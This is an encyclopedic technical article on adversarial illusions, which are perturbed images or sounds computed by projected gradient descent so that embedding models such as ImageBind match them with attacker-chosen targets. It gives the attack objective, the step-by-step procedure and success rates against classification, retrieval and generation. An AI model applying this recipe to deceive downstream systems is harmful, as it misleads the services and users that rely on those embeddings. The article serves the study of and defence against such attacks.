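# Adversarial illusions in ImageBind-style embedding models

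## How ImageBind and similar models join several kinds of input

An adversarial illusion is an image, sound or thermal image that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model matches it with something unrelated, while people notice little or no change. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues made one from a recording of a barking dog. It still sounded much like the original, but software that relied on the model's output treated it as a classical concert.

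Adversarial illusions work on models that turn several kinds of input, or modalities, into vectors in one common space. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues at Meta (2023) introduced the best-known of these models in *ImageBind*. ImageBind covers six modalities: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. It is a binding model, meaning that it builds its joint embedding space by training each of the others against a single anchor modality, which in ImageBind is images.

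### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is the vector that a neural network, the encoder, computes from an input. A good encoder gives inputs with similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The alignment of two inputs is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The alignment of a set of pairs is the mean of the pairs' alignments.

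Encoders for different modalities initially produce unrelated vectors for a photograph of a dog and the word "dog". Contrastive training links them by adjusting the encoders until the vectors of matching examples, such as a picture and its caption, are closer to each other than to the vectors of other examples. CLIP, a 2021 image-and-text model trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, made the method popular.

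ImageBind uses a standard contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Take a batch, the group of matched pairs that one training step handles together. One encoder turns the *i*-th image into a vector *q*ᵢ and another turns its partner, say a sound, into *k*ᵢ, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is their cosine similarity. The loss for that image is

$$L_{\mathcal I,\mathcal M}=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j/\tau)}$$

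The fraction is the true partner's share of the total score when every sound in the batch is scored against the image. The loss falls as that share approaches 1. Girdhar and colleagues add the same term in the other direction, scoring every image in the batch against each sound. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the score. For sound they used τ = 0.05 and batches of 2,048 pairs. At that temperature, a lead of 0.2 in cosine similarity multiplies a candidate's score by *e*⁴, or about 55.

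Suppose the true partner has a similarity of 0.3 and each of the 2,047 others has 0.1. The partner's share of the total is then 2.6%. If the others drop to 0 while the partner stays at 0.3, its share rises to about 16%. If every similarity rises by the same amount, the share does not change, because the increase cancels out of the fraction. The loss therefore falls only when the partner's similarity rises relative to the others', so matching pairs can end up with fairly low similarities. Zhang and colleagues measured a mean alignment of 0.29 in ImageBind between 100 ImageNet photographs and their correct labels, against 0.09 for photographs and labels matched at random.

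Girdhar and colleagues also tried a simpler objective for depth, which pulls each depth map's vector toward the vector of its image without pushing it away from the vectors of other images. This objective gave 25.2% accuracy on a test of indoor scenes, compared with 31.7% for the contrastive loss and 29.0% for the two together.

### How Girdhar and colleagues built ImageBind

Learning a joint space directly would require many recordings of all six modalities together, which nobody has. But images occur naturally alongside each of the other modalities. Video comes with a soundtrack, some cameras record depth or heat along with the ordinary picture, and people who wear a camera can also wear a motion sensor.

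The ImageBind team started from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP already trained on billions of captioned pictures. They froze its image encoder (630 million parameters) and text encoder (302 million) so that later training could not change them. They then trained four new encoders, for sound, depth, heat and motion, against the frozen image encoder. Each batch held only one kind of pair, such as video frames and their soundtracks. Training changed only the new encoder, so it moved the vector of a soundtrack towards the fixed vector of its video frames.

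| Modality | Source of the pairs with images | Number of pairs | Form in which the encoder receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Captioned web pictures (OpenCLIP) | billions | sequence of word pieces |
| Sound | AudioSet, YouTube clips | about 2 million | mel-spectrogram |
| Depth | SUN RGB-D, indoor scenes | about 5,000 | one-channel image |
| Thermal | LLVIP, street scenes in low light | 12,025 | one-channel image |
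| Motion | Ego4D, video from body-worn cameras | about 510,000 | six sensor tracks over five seconds |

Most of these inputs reach their encoder as images. A mel-spectrogram is an image of a sound, with time along one axis and, here, 128 frequency bands along the other. The brightness of each point shows loudness. Depth and thermal readings become one-channel images, like black-and-white photographs, after the depth values are converted to disparity, which is larger for nearer objects. ImageBind can therefore use the same type of network, the Vision Transformer, for images, sound, depth and heat. This network cuts an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence. Motion data, from three accelerometer axes and three gyroscope axes, go through a small transformer of their own instead. A final linear layer on every encoder brings its output to a common length.

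The amount of training data varies enormously between modalities. Girdhar and colleagues had so few image-depth pairs that they repeated each one 50 times per pass. The content is also narrow, since the depth encoder trained only on scenes of rooms and the thermal encoder only on street scenes. The researchers used no captions or class labels for any of the four new modalities.

### Emergent alignment

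Six modalities form fifteen possible pairs, and ImageBind's training covers only the five that include images. Sound and text are one of the ten untrained pairs, but their embeddings still line up. Training moved the embedding of a dog's bark towards those of dog pictures, and OpenCLIP's training had already put the word "dog" near those pictures. This agreement between matching inputs from an untrained pair is called emergent alignment. It also lets an attacker who alters an input in one modality target modalities never paired with it in training.

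The quality of the image encoder, which serves as the anchor, affects accuracy on the other kinds of input. When Girdhar and colleagues replaced a small image encoder with a large one and kept the other encoders the same size, accuracy rose by 7% for depth and 4% for sound, even though the larger image encoder adds no information about sound.

Zhang and colleagues use images and sounds as an example of emergent alignment, and write that the training data contain no such pairs. That does not fit ImageBind, which learned sound from video frames and their soundtracks, or AudioCLIP, the other model they attacked. A better example in ImageBind is sound and text, which they describe as emergent elsewhere in the paper.

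The standard measure of emergent alignment is zero-shot classification, which involves no training on labelled examples of the task. The tester writes each class name into a set of stock sentences such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the sentences, and averages their embeddings into one vector per class. The tester then assigns each input to the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the input's embedding. Girdhar and colleagues used CLIP's sentences about photographs even for sounds and depth maps.

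ImageBind reached 66.9% on ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds, where guessing gave 2.75%. On the NYU-v2 depth maps, which show ten kinds of room, it reached 54.0%, against 10% for guessing. On LLVIP, it distinguished pedestrians from patches of street in thermal images with 63.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. If guessing is scored as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100, these results are about 66, 49 and 27. On motion data covering 108 activities, ImageBind reached 25.0%, or 24 on the same scale, which is no better than its result on thermal images.

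Even the lower figures may overstate how well the binding works. A depth map looks a bit like a grey photograph, and OpenCLIP's ordinary image encoder, with no depth training, already scored 41.9% on NYU-v2. Training a depth encoder added 12 points. For thermal images, *LanguageBind* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported 82.2% on LLVIP for a plain OpenCLIP image encoder, well above the thermal encoder that Girdhar and colleagues had trained. Its ImageBind figure is identical to the one in the original paper, so the OpenCLIP and ImageBind results probably come from separate test runs, and different prompts or crops could explain part of the gap. Still, ImageBind matches unaltered thermal images to text only weakly, so an attack that overturns this match has less to overcome than an attack on sound.

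### Retrieval and generation

Retrieval uses the same comparison for search. The system embeds a query, ranks stored items by their cosine similarity to it, and returns the top ones. This is harder than classification because the right item has to rank above many similar ones. With written captions as queries, ImageBind ranked the right recording first for 6.0% of the captions in the Clotho collection of 1,045 clips, and among the first ten for 28.4%. On the 796 clips of AudioCaps, the figures were 9.3% and 42.3%. These results are far above chance, but a user looking for a particular recording would usually not find it at the top.

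In generation, a model produces a picture or text from an embedding. Girdhar and colleagues gave ImageBind's sound embeddings to a version of the image generator DALL-E 2 designed to take CLIP text embeddings, and it produced plausible pictures without retraining. They made the same substitution in Detic, an object detector, which could then find a dog in a photograph from the sound of barking. Two public systems, BindDiffusion for images and PandaGPT for text, also generate from ImageBind embeddings.

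Classification, retrieval and generation are downstream tasks, which use only the vector, not the original input. This makes a binding model easy to reuse, since a new application doesn't need its own encoder. It also means that a vector in the wrong place misrepresents the input to every application that uses it.

### AudioCLIP, LanguageBind and UniBind

A joint space can use an anchor other than images, or no anchor at all. AudioCLIP (Guzhov, Raue and colleagues, 2021), which predates ImageBind, adds a sound encoder to CLIP and trains all three pairs directly, with one loss term each for text with images, text with sound, and images with sound. Each training example came from an AudioSet clip and consisted of the soundtrack, one video frame, and the names of the classes that annotators had assigned to the clip. The researchers first froze CLIP and trained only the sound encoder. They then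 tuned all three encoders together, because AudioSet's frames and labels differ from the captioned pictures on which CLIP had trained.

AudioCLIP therefore has no untrained pairs and no emergent alignment. Girdhar and colleagues objected to calling its results on sound "zero-shot" because its training text consisted of class names for sounds, which seems a fair objection. On ESC-50, AudioCLIP scored 69.4% against ImageBind's 66.9%, a surprisingly small gain from the extra supervision. The gain was much larger on UrbanSound8K, which covers ten kinds of city noise.

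LanguageBind uses text as the anchor. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that most applications compare an input with words, so linking the two through images only loses accuracy. They froze OpenCLIP's text encoder and trained encoders for video, infrared, depth and sound to match its embeddings. Each encoder started as a copy of OpenCLIP's image encoder and was adapted with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

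LanguageBind needs captions for every kind of input, but captioned depth maps and infrared images barely exist, so Zhu and colleagues generated them. They collected three million short videos, used one model to estimate depth from the frames and another to render the frames as infrared images, and used further models to write and polish the captions. Another million pairs matched sound with text. Much of LanguageBind's infrared training therefore relied on generated images, though it scores well on real ones.

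The choice of anchor weakens performance on pairs of inputs that lose their direct training. ImageBind is trained on pairs of images and sounds, while LanguageBind is not. When Zhu and colleagues used images to search for sounds, LanguageBind ranked the right sound first in 10.6% of cases on the AVE dataset, compared with 36.9% for ImageBind. On VGGSound the figures were 10.0% and 28.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe the results on untrained pairs as significant gains, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They tested on a random tenth of each dataset, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

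Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBind*, raised a different objection to ImageBind, that a class name alone describes a class poorly. Pictures of helicopters, for example, vary in ways that the word "helicopter" does not cover. They asked language models such as GPT-4 to write descriptions of each category and had image-captioning models describe actual examples. For each class, UniBind selects the 50 descriptions closest to the sentence "A photo of a [category]" and keeps all 50 vectors as the centre of the class. An input's score for the class is its highest cosine similarity with any of these vectors, whereas ImageBind would use a single average.

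The second part of the method trains a linear layer on top of each frozen encoder to pull inputs towards their descriptions. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, only the fine-tuned version uses this training, so the zero-shot gains come from the better descriptions alone. They call the centres "modality-agnostic", but the centres are vectors from a frozen text encoder, so text anchors the other inputs much as it does in LanguageBind.

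| Zero-shot accuracy | ESC-50 (sound) | UrbanSound8K (sound) | LLVIP (thermal) | NYU-v2 (depth) | ImageNet (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 66.9% | 41.7% | 63.4% | 54.0% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 69.4% | 68.8% | – | – | – |
| LanguageBind | 91.8% | – | 87.2% | 65.1% | – |
| UniBind | 71.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | – | 83.3% |

The UniBind row is for the version built on PointBind, which extends ImageBind to three-dimensional point clouds. This version scores 21 points higher than ImageBind on UrbanSound8K even though both use the same sound encoder, so a low zero-shot score can come from badly chosen words for the classes as easily as from a poor embedding of the sound.

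### What developers use in 2026

General-purpose embedding models have since moved to a different design. Google released one in public preview on 10 March 2026, announced by Choi and Duerig (2026) in *Gemini Embedding 2*. In the technical report of the same name, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that separate encoders that share only an output space cannot handle an input that mixes modalities, such as a picture with a question about it. Gemini Embedding 2 instead converts text, images, video and sound into tokens and runs them through one transformer, which starts from the weights of Google's Gemini model. It then averages the resulting token vectors and projects the average to 3,072 dimensions.

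Training is still contrastive and compares cosine similarities within a batch, but no single modality serves as the anchor. Shanbhogue and colleagues mixed many tasks, some within one modality and some across two. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* documentation lists text, images, video, audio and PDF files as inputs, but not the depth, heat and motion data that ImageBind accepts.

Open models are built in similar ways. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reuses the shared transformer of Qwen2.5-Omni, a chat model that already handled text, images, video and sound, and removes the part that generates speech. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) is closer to ImageBind's method: it freezes an existing embedding model for text, images and video, freezes a sound encoder, and trains only a connector between the two. A later version keeps the existing model's outputs for text, images and video bit-for-bit identical,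 which implies that an image illusion computed against that model for a text target would work unchanged on the new one.

Recent comparisons of embedding models mostly omit ImageBind. The video and sound result tables in *Syn-Omni* (2026), for example, cover models such as e5-omni, WAVE and LCO-Emb, but not ImageBind. Researchers studying illusions have been slower to switch to newer models. *Breaking the Illusion*, by Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, tested a defence on ImageBind in November 2025 and still called the model state of the art. Results from such tests apply to separate encoders aligned to a frozen anchor. Gemini Embedding 2 also uses a contrastive loss and cosine comparison, so there is reason to suspect a similar weakness. But it is a single transformer with a very different size and training, so the success rates measured on ImageBind cannot be assumed to apply to it.

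## What an adversarial illusion is and how it is computed

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced adversarial illusions in August 2023 in *Ceci n'est pas une pomme*, with a handful of examples on ImageBind. They then worked with two more researchers to expand it into a longer paper (Zhang et al., 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference and won a Distinguished Paper Award.

An attacker starts with an input *x* and can choose any target *y* in another modality. An altered version of *x* is an illusion if it still appears similar to *x* to a person but "collides" with *y* in the joint embedding space. Strictly, a collision would mean that the two embeddings are identical. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that a small alteration may not be able to make them identical, because different encoders place their vectors in somewhat different regions. They care about whether applications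 act on the target instead of the original, so their definition sets no minimum cosine similarity.

Text can be the target but not the altered input, because the method adds a small number to every value of the input, and a sentence has no values that an attacker could change slightly. Their 2023 abstract is therefore too broad when it describes the attack as possible for an input in any modality. The 2024 abstract mentions only altering an image or a sound.

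### The objective

Let *f* be the encoder for the input, *g* the encoder for the target and δ the perturbation, which holds one number for each value of the input. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\;\ell(\delta)=1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The loss falls to 0 as the alignment rises to 1. The constraint is the perturbation bound, which applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. With ε = 16/255, a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may become anything from 84 to 116. An ImageBind image measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives 150,528 values.

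For sound, the meaning of ε depends on the encoder's input. ImageBind takes a mel-spectrogram, whose values are loudness levels, while AudioCLIP takes the waveform. Zhang and colleagues tried the same five bounds on both, from 0.005 to 0.5, but the same bound does not allow the same audible change in each.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker minimises the loss with projected gradient descent, a standard method in research on adversarial examples. The method uses gradients to adjust the input while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses them to adjust the weights.

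1. Encode the target once. Its vector *t* = *g*(*y*) stays the same throughout, so the attacker has no further use for the target's encoder.
2. Start with δ = 0 and encode *x* + δ to get the vector *u*.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every value of the input. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss: δ ← δ − α · sign(∇ℓ).
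5. Clip the result. Any δᵢ beyond ε or −ε goes back to the nearest limit, and any pixel outside the valid range goes back to its edge. This is the "projection".
6. Encode the new *x* + δ and repeat from step 3.

The gradient of the cosine with respect to the embedding *u* shows where the steps lead:

$$\nabla_u\cos(u,t)=\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert}\left(\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}-\cos(u,t)\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

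The bracket is the target's direction minus its component along *u*. For an unrelated image and text, the cosine is near 0, so the gradient points almost straight at the target. Backpropagation through the encoder then converts this gradient into one for each pixel.

Step 4 uses the sign of the gradient because this lowers the loss the most when each value can move by only a small amount α. A small step changes the loss by about Σ*g*ᵢδᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for value *i* and δᵢ is the change in that value. This sum falls the most, by αΣ|*g*ᵢ|, when every value moves by the full α in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. The network may respond very little to a change in any single value, but the responses add up over 150,528 values.

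A sign step has the same size however small the gradient is, so it can overshoot near the end of the run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore reduced the step size gradually along a cosine curve, which is unrelated to cosine similarity. Their 2023 formula had no clipping step, and they did not evaluate how noticeable the changes were. The 2024 paper introduced the bounded version.

Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 steps for their main experiments. At ε = 16/255, this raised the mean alignment of ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen labels from 0.09 to 0.96. The angle between the embeddings fell from 85 degrees to 17, whereas a photograph and its correct label are about 73 degrees apart. A separate run of 200 steps reached an alignment of 0.77, still far more than classification needs. In their instructions for repeating the experiments, they note that fewer than 50 steps fool most models.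 The white-box experiments ran on a single Nvidia 2080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming.

### Why cosine similarity

ImageBind's training compares embeddings by their dot product, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose cosine similarity for the attack because modalities that training never paired, such as sound and text, have different normalisations. A copy of ImageBind's code on Hugging Face scales each vector to length 1, then multiplies it by 5 for depth and motion, 10 for heat and a learned number for text. Images have no factor. The code also defines a factor of 20 for sound but skips it when the model runs. That factor is 1 divided by the training temperature of 0.05, so it would apply the temperature to the vector instead of in the loss. A dot product would depend on these factors as well as on the angle between two embeddings.

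In ImageBind, the choice between cosine similarity and the dot product has little effect on the attack. If all vectors of a modality have the same length, the dot product is the cosine times a positive constant. This constant does not change the sign of any gradient, so step 4 would make the same updates. Cosine similarity is mainly useful for reporting results on a common scale.

The choice between the dot product and the cosine matters when vector lengths vary. Given several clips of one recording, the same code averages their vectors, and the average is shorter than the vectors themselves if they point in different directions. If the clips' vectors pointed in more similar directions, the dot product with the target could rise even though the cosine stayed the same.

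### What the attacker knows

In the basic, white-box attack, the attacker has the encoders and their weights, and can compute gradients. The attacker controls only the input, not the application or the encoder, and does not know how the victim's application uses the embedding. An attacker without the weights can compute an illusion on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the target encoder, or can send the target encoder many queries.

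For ImageBind, it is realistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the encoder, because anyone can download it. A company may keep its application secret but still build it on a public encoder. Bagdasaryan said in UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium* that relying on outside embeddings opens even private pipelines to attack.

The application also does not need to accept the target's modality. To align an image with a sentence, the attacker runs the text encoder once, on their own machine, so accepting only images does not protect a service from this attack.

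### Why the attack does not need to know the task

The application is a function *h* that takes an embedding and returns a label, a search result or a picture. If *f*(*x* + δ) lies close to *g*(*y*), then *h* should return roughly what it would return for the attacker's target. This is the argument for calling the attack task-agnostic, and it holds only if *h* takes no input other than the embedding, does not check which modality the embedding came from, and gives similar outputs for nearby embeddings.

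Downstream tasks on ImageBind embeddings use only the vector, but the attack stops working when another component processes the input itself. Zhang and colleagues gave their illusions to an ordinary image classifier that does not use ImageBind. It still recognised the original object in 77% of them, compared with 85% of the unaltered photographs, and never gave the attacker's label. Akbarian and colleagues report the same figures and write that the classifier does not "yet" predict the target, but there is no reason to expect a classifier that works from the pixels to do so. In ImageBind's space, by contrast, the altered images had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with their unaltered versions and 0.72 with the target.

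BindDiffusion and PandaGPT, the applications in these experiments, also accept an ImageBind vector from any encoder without checking its modality. The modality can still affect the output. PandaGPT's developers fine-tuned it only on images and text, and it sometimes describes a sound as if it were a picture. An application could treat an implausibly close match as a warning, since a full-strength illusion lies far closer to its target than a photograph does to its own label. An attacker who expected this check could stop the descent as soon as the target ranked first.

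An attacker can compute an illusion without knowing the task, but its success varies because not every task treats nearby vectors alike. A classifier picks the highest-scoring label, so an illusion with no more than organic alignment to the target can fool it. The same illusion usually fails to control a generated image. Zhang and colleagues show that the pictures generated from the recording of the barking dog move gradually from the dog towards a concert as the recording's cosine similarity with the text "a classical concert" rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

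The argument also assumes that the input reaches the encoder unchanged. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an illusion rounds its perturbation. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their transfer tests by saving the illusions as raw arrays. Rounding probably matters little at 16/255 but could matter at 1/255, where each value can only change by one level or not at all. Heavier processing weakens an illusion far more. When Akbarian and colleagues passed the altered images through a generative model that redraws its input, their mean cosine with the target fell from 0.72 to 0.12.

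An attacker who knows about a processing step before the encoder can include it in the optimisation, as Zhang and colleagues did for JPEG compression. The attacker therefore has to know or guess how the input is processed before it reaches the encoder, but can ignore any later steps.

### Other attacks that resemble illusions

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker aims for |
|---|---|---|
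| Adversarial illusion | one input | an embedding close to one chosen target |
| Untargeted adversarial example | one input | any wrong output |
| Targeted example against a classifier | one input | one chosen label from one classifier |
| Backdoor | the training data or the model's weights | a chosen output whenever a trigger appears |
| Adversarial hub | one item in a searchable collection | an embedding close to many queries |

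Adversarial illusions are computed with the same optimisation as other adversarial examples, but with a different loss. Even the loss is similar when the target is a zero-shot classifier, which also compares cosines. The objection that illusions are just adversarial examples is therefore partly right. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues respond that illusions target an embedding, work across tasks and modalities, and reach alignments far above organic ones. A conventional targeted attack on a classifier needs the list of labels because it raises the chosen label's score and pushes down the others. An illusion doesn't need this list, so the same altered image can also be passed to a search engine or an image generator that the attacker has never seen.

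Untargeted attacks are easier because any sufficiently wrong answer counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues matched each input with a random target to avoid choosing easy ones.

An attack can also target the output of a generative model. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, altered images by at most 1/255 per value to change the captions a model wrote for them, for example to send users to a malicious website. In that attack, the attacker chooses the caption, while someone who makes an illusion chooses only the embedding and leaves the wording to whatever model uses it. An illusion therefore gives less control over any one output but works on more systems.

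An attacker needs access before or during training to plant a backdoor, but any input that carries the trigger then activates it without further computation. Adversarial illusions work on an encoder trained on clean data, so inspecting the training data would not prevent them. Each combination of input and target needs its own run of gradient descent.

Hubs are the closest relatives. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used the same bounded descent but replaced the single target with the average of *n* query embeddings, each scaled to length 1:

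$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{g(q_j)}{\lVert g(q_j)\rVert}$$

For a given set of queries, a higher cosine with *c* means a higher mean cosine with the queries. In a collection of 5,000 images, an altered image computed from 100 random captions ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The most frequent natural hub, an unaltered image that lies near many captions, ranked first for 102.

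With *n* = 1, the average is the embedding of a single target and the hub objective becomes the illusion objective, so there is no sharp line between hubs and illusions. Some of the hubs were aimed only at queries about one concept, such as cars, and could reasonably count as illusions with a broad target. It is more useful to distinguish the two by the attacker's purpose. A hub is meant to make one item turn up in many searches, while an illusion is meant to make one input pass for one particular thing.

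### Borderline cases

An alteration can be visible without changing what a picture shows. A grainy photograph of an apple still shows an apple, so it counts as similar to the original. If someone paints a pear over the apple and the model matches the result with "a pear", the model is right and there is no illusion. The bound ε is only a rough substitute for this judgement. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which an image looks much the same after changes larger than 0.3 of the pixel range, and others in which smaller changes turn it into an image of something else. At 16/255, or about 0.06, most photographs probably still look similar enough to the original, but this is an assumption about people that the success rates don't test, since they measure only how models respond. A claim that people notice nothing would need a test with viewers.

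The target may also be related to the original. Some passages in both papers describe illusions as matches with unrelated content, but by definition the attacker only has to choose the target. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples aligns a photograph of a man in a suit with the text "a man in prison cell". A false match of this kind could do more harm than an absurd one because it is easier to believe. It is also weaker evidence of the attacker's power, since related inputs may start out closer together. This problem is severe when there are only two possible labels. The thermal-image classifier mistakenly gave 32% of unaltered images the attacker's label, which shows why a success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for unaltered inputs.

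The target can be a sentence that no real image depicts. In the first example from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the input is René Magritte's painting of an apple and the target is his remark "Everything we see hides another thing." The text encoder turns this sentence into a vector like any other, so the loss is well defined and the descent runs as usual, but the result is harder to judge. For a target such as "sheep", a researcher can compare the illusion's alignment with that of real photographs of sheep and check whether a classifier labels it "sheep". Magritte's sentence has no matching photographs or class label, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could only show the picture and the text that generators produced from the altered painting, and leave readers to decide whether they fit the quotation.

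## False matches in zero-shot classification and retrieval

When the target is a class label, an attack succeeds if the zero-shot classifier gives the altered input the attacker's label. In work published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on photographs, sounds and thermal images, and a retrieval test on sounds. They drew 100 random examples from each of four datasets: ImageNet for photographs, AudioSet for sounds with class names, AudioCaps for sounds with full captions, and LLVIP for thermal images. For the first three, they shuffled the texts so that each input had another example's text as its target. Each thermal image had one of two labels, and its target was the other label. They computed illusions at five perturbation bounds, with 7,500 steps of gradient descent for photographs and sounds.

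Because of the shuffle, the same texts serve as both true matches and false targets, so organic and adversarial alignment can be compared directly. The samples are small, though. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 97%, and a measured rate near 50% could be off by 10 points either way.

### Why a false match can be closer than a true one

True pairs end up with low similarities partly because contrastive training only requires them to be more similar than mismatched pairs. Training also has to find one set of weights that works for billions of pairs, and a photograph contains much that its label leaves out, such as the background or the time of day. The attacker's problem is far easier because it involves only one input and one target, with no other pairs to keep apart.

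The attacker also has plenty of values to adjust. ImageBind's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, according to a comparison of binding models in *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), while a colour image has 150,528 values. For small changes, the embedding moves roughly linearly:

$$\Delta u\approx J\delta$$

Here *J* is a 1,024 × 150,528 matrix giving the sensitivity of each embedding dimension to each input value. Because there are 147 input values for every embedding dimension, many different perturbations will usually move the embedding in any given direction. The perturbation bound mainly limits how far the embedding can move.

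A classifier doesn't even need a close match, because it picks the label with the highest similarity, however low that is. An illusion with embedding *u* and target label *t* succeeds when its margin is positive:

$$m(u)=\cos(u,t)-\max_{k\neq t}\cos(u,t_k)$$

ImageBind's mean alignment is 0.288 for true labels and 0.089 for random ones, so an attacker has to close a gap of about 0.20 for the target label to overtake the true one. Moving the embedding toward the target also moves it away from the true label, which helps close the gap. The target may still not rank first, because labels that resemble it rise too, and for a third of the unaltered photographs some wrong label already ranks first.

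An attack can succeed with little alignment. Zhang and colleagues stopped their query-based attack, which uses no gradients, once the classifier gave the attacker's label. It succeeded 98% of the time on ImageBind, with a mean alignment to the target of only 0.26, slightly below the organic level.

At high alignment, geometry nearly guarantees success. The angle between *u* and another label is at least the angle between that label and the target, minus the angle between *u* and the target. So *u* is closer to the target than to the other label whenever the two labels are more than twice as far apart, in degrees, as *u* and the target. At an alignment of 0.955, *u* is about 17 degrees from the target, so it is closer to the target than to any label more than 34 degrees from the target (a cosine below about 0.83). At 0.574, the angle is 55 degrees and the guarantee covers only labels more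 than 110 degrees from the target. The attack can still succeed at that alignment, but success depends on where the other labels lie.

### Photographs

| Perturbation bound | ImageBind: alignment with target | ImageBind: success | AudioCLIP: alignment with target | AudioCLIP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.089 | 0% | 0.067 | 1% |
| 1/255 | 0.574 | 93% | 0.356 | 90% |
| 4/255 | 0.868 | 100% | 0.651 | 100% |
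| 8/255 | 0.924 | 100% | 0.732 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.955 | 100% | 0.784 | 100% |
| 32/255 | 0.969 | 100% | 0.807 | 100% |
| *True label, unaltered photograph* | *0.288* | *67% correct* | *0.145* | *27% correct* |

At the smallest perturbation bound, ImageBind illusions have twice the alignment of true pairs. Alignment rises by 0.485 on average, or about three millionths for each of the 150,528 input values. ImageBind assigns the attacker's label to 93% of altered photographs, compared with 67% of unaltered photographs that it labels correctly.

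At a bound of 1/255, the illusions' alignment has a standard deviation of 0.15, so some photographs are much harder to align with the target than others. At 16/255 the standard deviation falls to 0.02. The success rate is already at its maximum at 4/255, so the further rise in alignment matters only for tasks that need a closer match than classification does.

AudioCLIP's illusions have lower alignment than ImageBind's at every bound but almost the same success rates. The mean alignments of true and random pairs differ by only 0.08 in AudioCLIP, compared with 0.20 in ImageBind, so a smaller rise in alignment is enough to overtake the true label. Alignment figures from different models therefore can't be compared directly as measures of attack strength.

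Akbarian and colleagues reran the attack on ImageBind in 2025 as the baseline for their defence. Alignment generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. The ready-made illusions they took from the original project had a mean alignment of 0.72, compared with 0.955 in the table. Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar value, 0.77, with 200 steps, so the ready-made illusions may come from a short run.

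### Sounds

ImageBind was not trained on pairs of sound and text, and their organic alignment is much weaker than that of images and text. Unaltered AudioSet clips have a mean alignment of 0.109 with their own class names, and the classifier ranks the right name first for 23% of them. AudioCaps recordings align more closely with their captions, at 0.214, but retrieval ranks the right caption first for only 13% of them.

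| Bound on spectrogram values | Classification: alignment with target | Classification: target first / in top five | Retrieval: alignment with target | Retrieval: target first / in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.011 | 1% / 6% | 0.025 | 0% / 0% |
| 0.005 | 0.109 | 13% / 34% | 0.126 | 1% / 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.277 | 67% / 95% | 0.332 | 48% / 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.776 | 100% / 100% | 0.864 | 99% / 100% |
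| 0.1 | 0.866 | 100% / 100% | 0.930 | 99% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.913 | 100% / 100% | 0.958 | 99% / 100% |

In the classification test at 0.005, the illusions are as close to their targets as real sounds are to their own class names, but only 13% succeed. Matching this organic level is not always enough because the target must also be closer to the clip than every other class name. Even an unaltered clip is usually closer to some wrong class name than to the right one. The barely altered clip may also still be fairly close to its true class name, which adds a competitor that an unaltered clip doesn't have.

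Retrieval needs a larger perturbation than classification. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the altered recordings have a higher alignment in the retrieval test (0.332 against 0.277), but fewer of them succeed. Captions describe their recordings better than class names do, so before the attack the true caption's alignment exceeds a random caption's by 0.19, compared with a gap of 0.10 for class names.

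In this retrieval test, the altered sound is the query and the system looks for the closest caption. In many search engines, a user would instead type a caption, and the attacker would have placed an altered recording in the collection. That recording competes with other people's recordings, so its rank depends directly on their organic alignment with the caption. At a bound of 0.05, the altered recording has an alignment of about 0.86 with its target caption, while the recording that really belongs to the caption averages 0.21, so the altered one would almost certainly rank first. Even at a bound of 0.01, where its alignment is 0.33, it would usually outrank the true recording. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure success in this direction, but these results follow fairly safely from their alignment figures.

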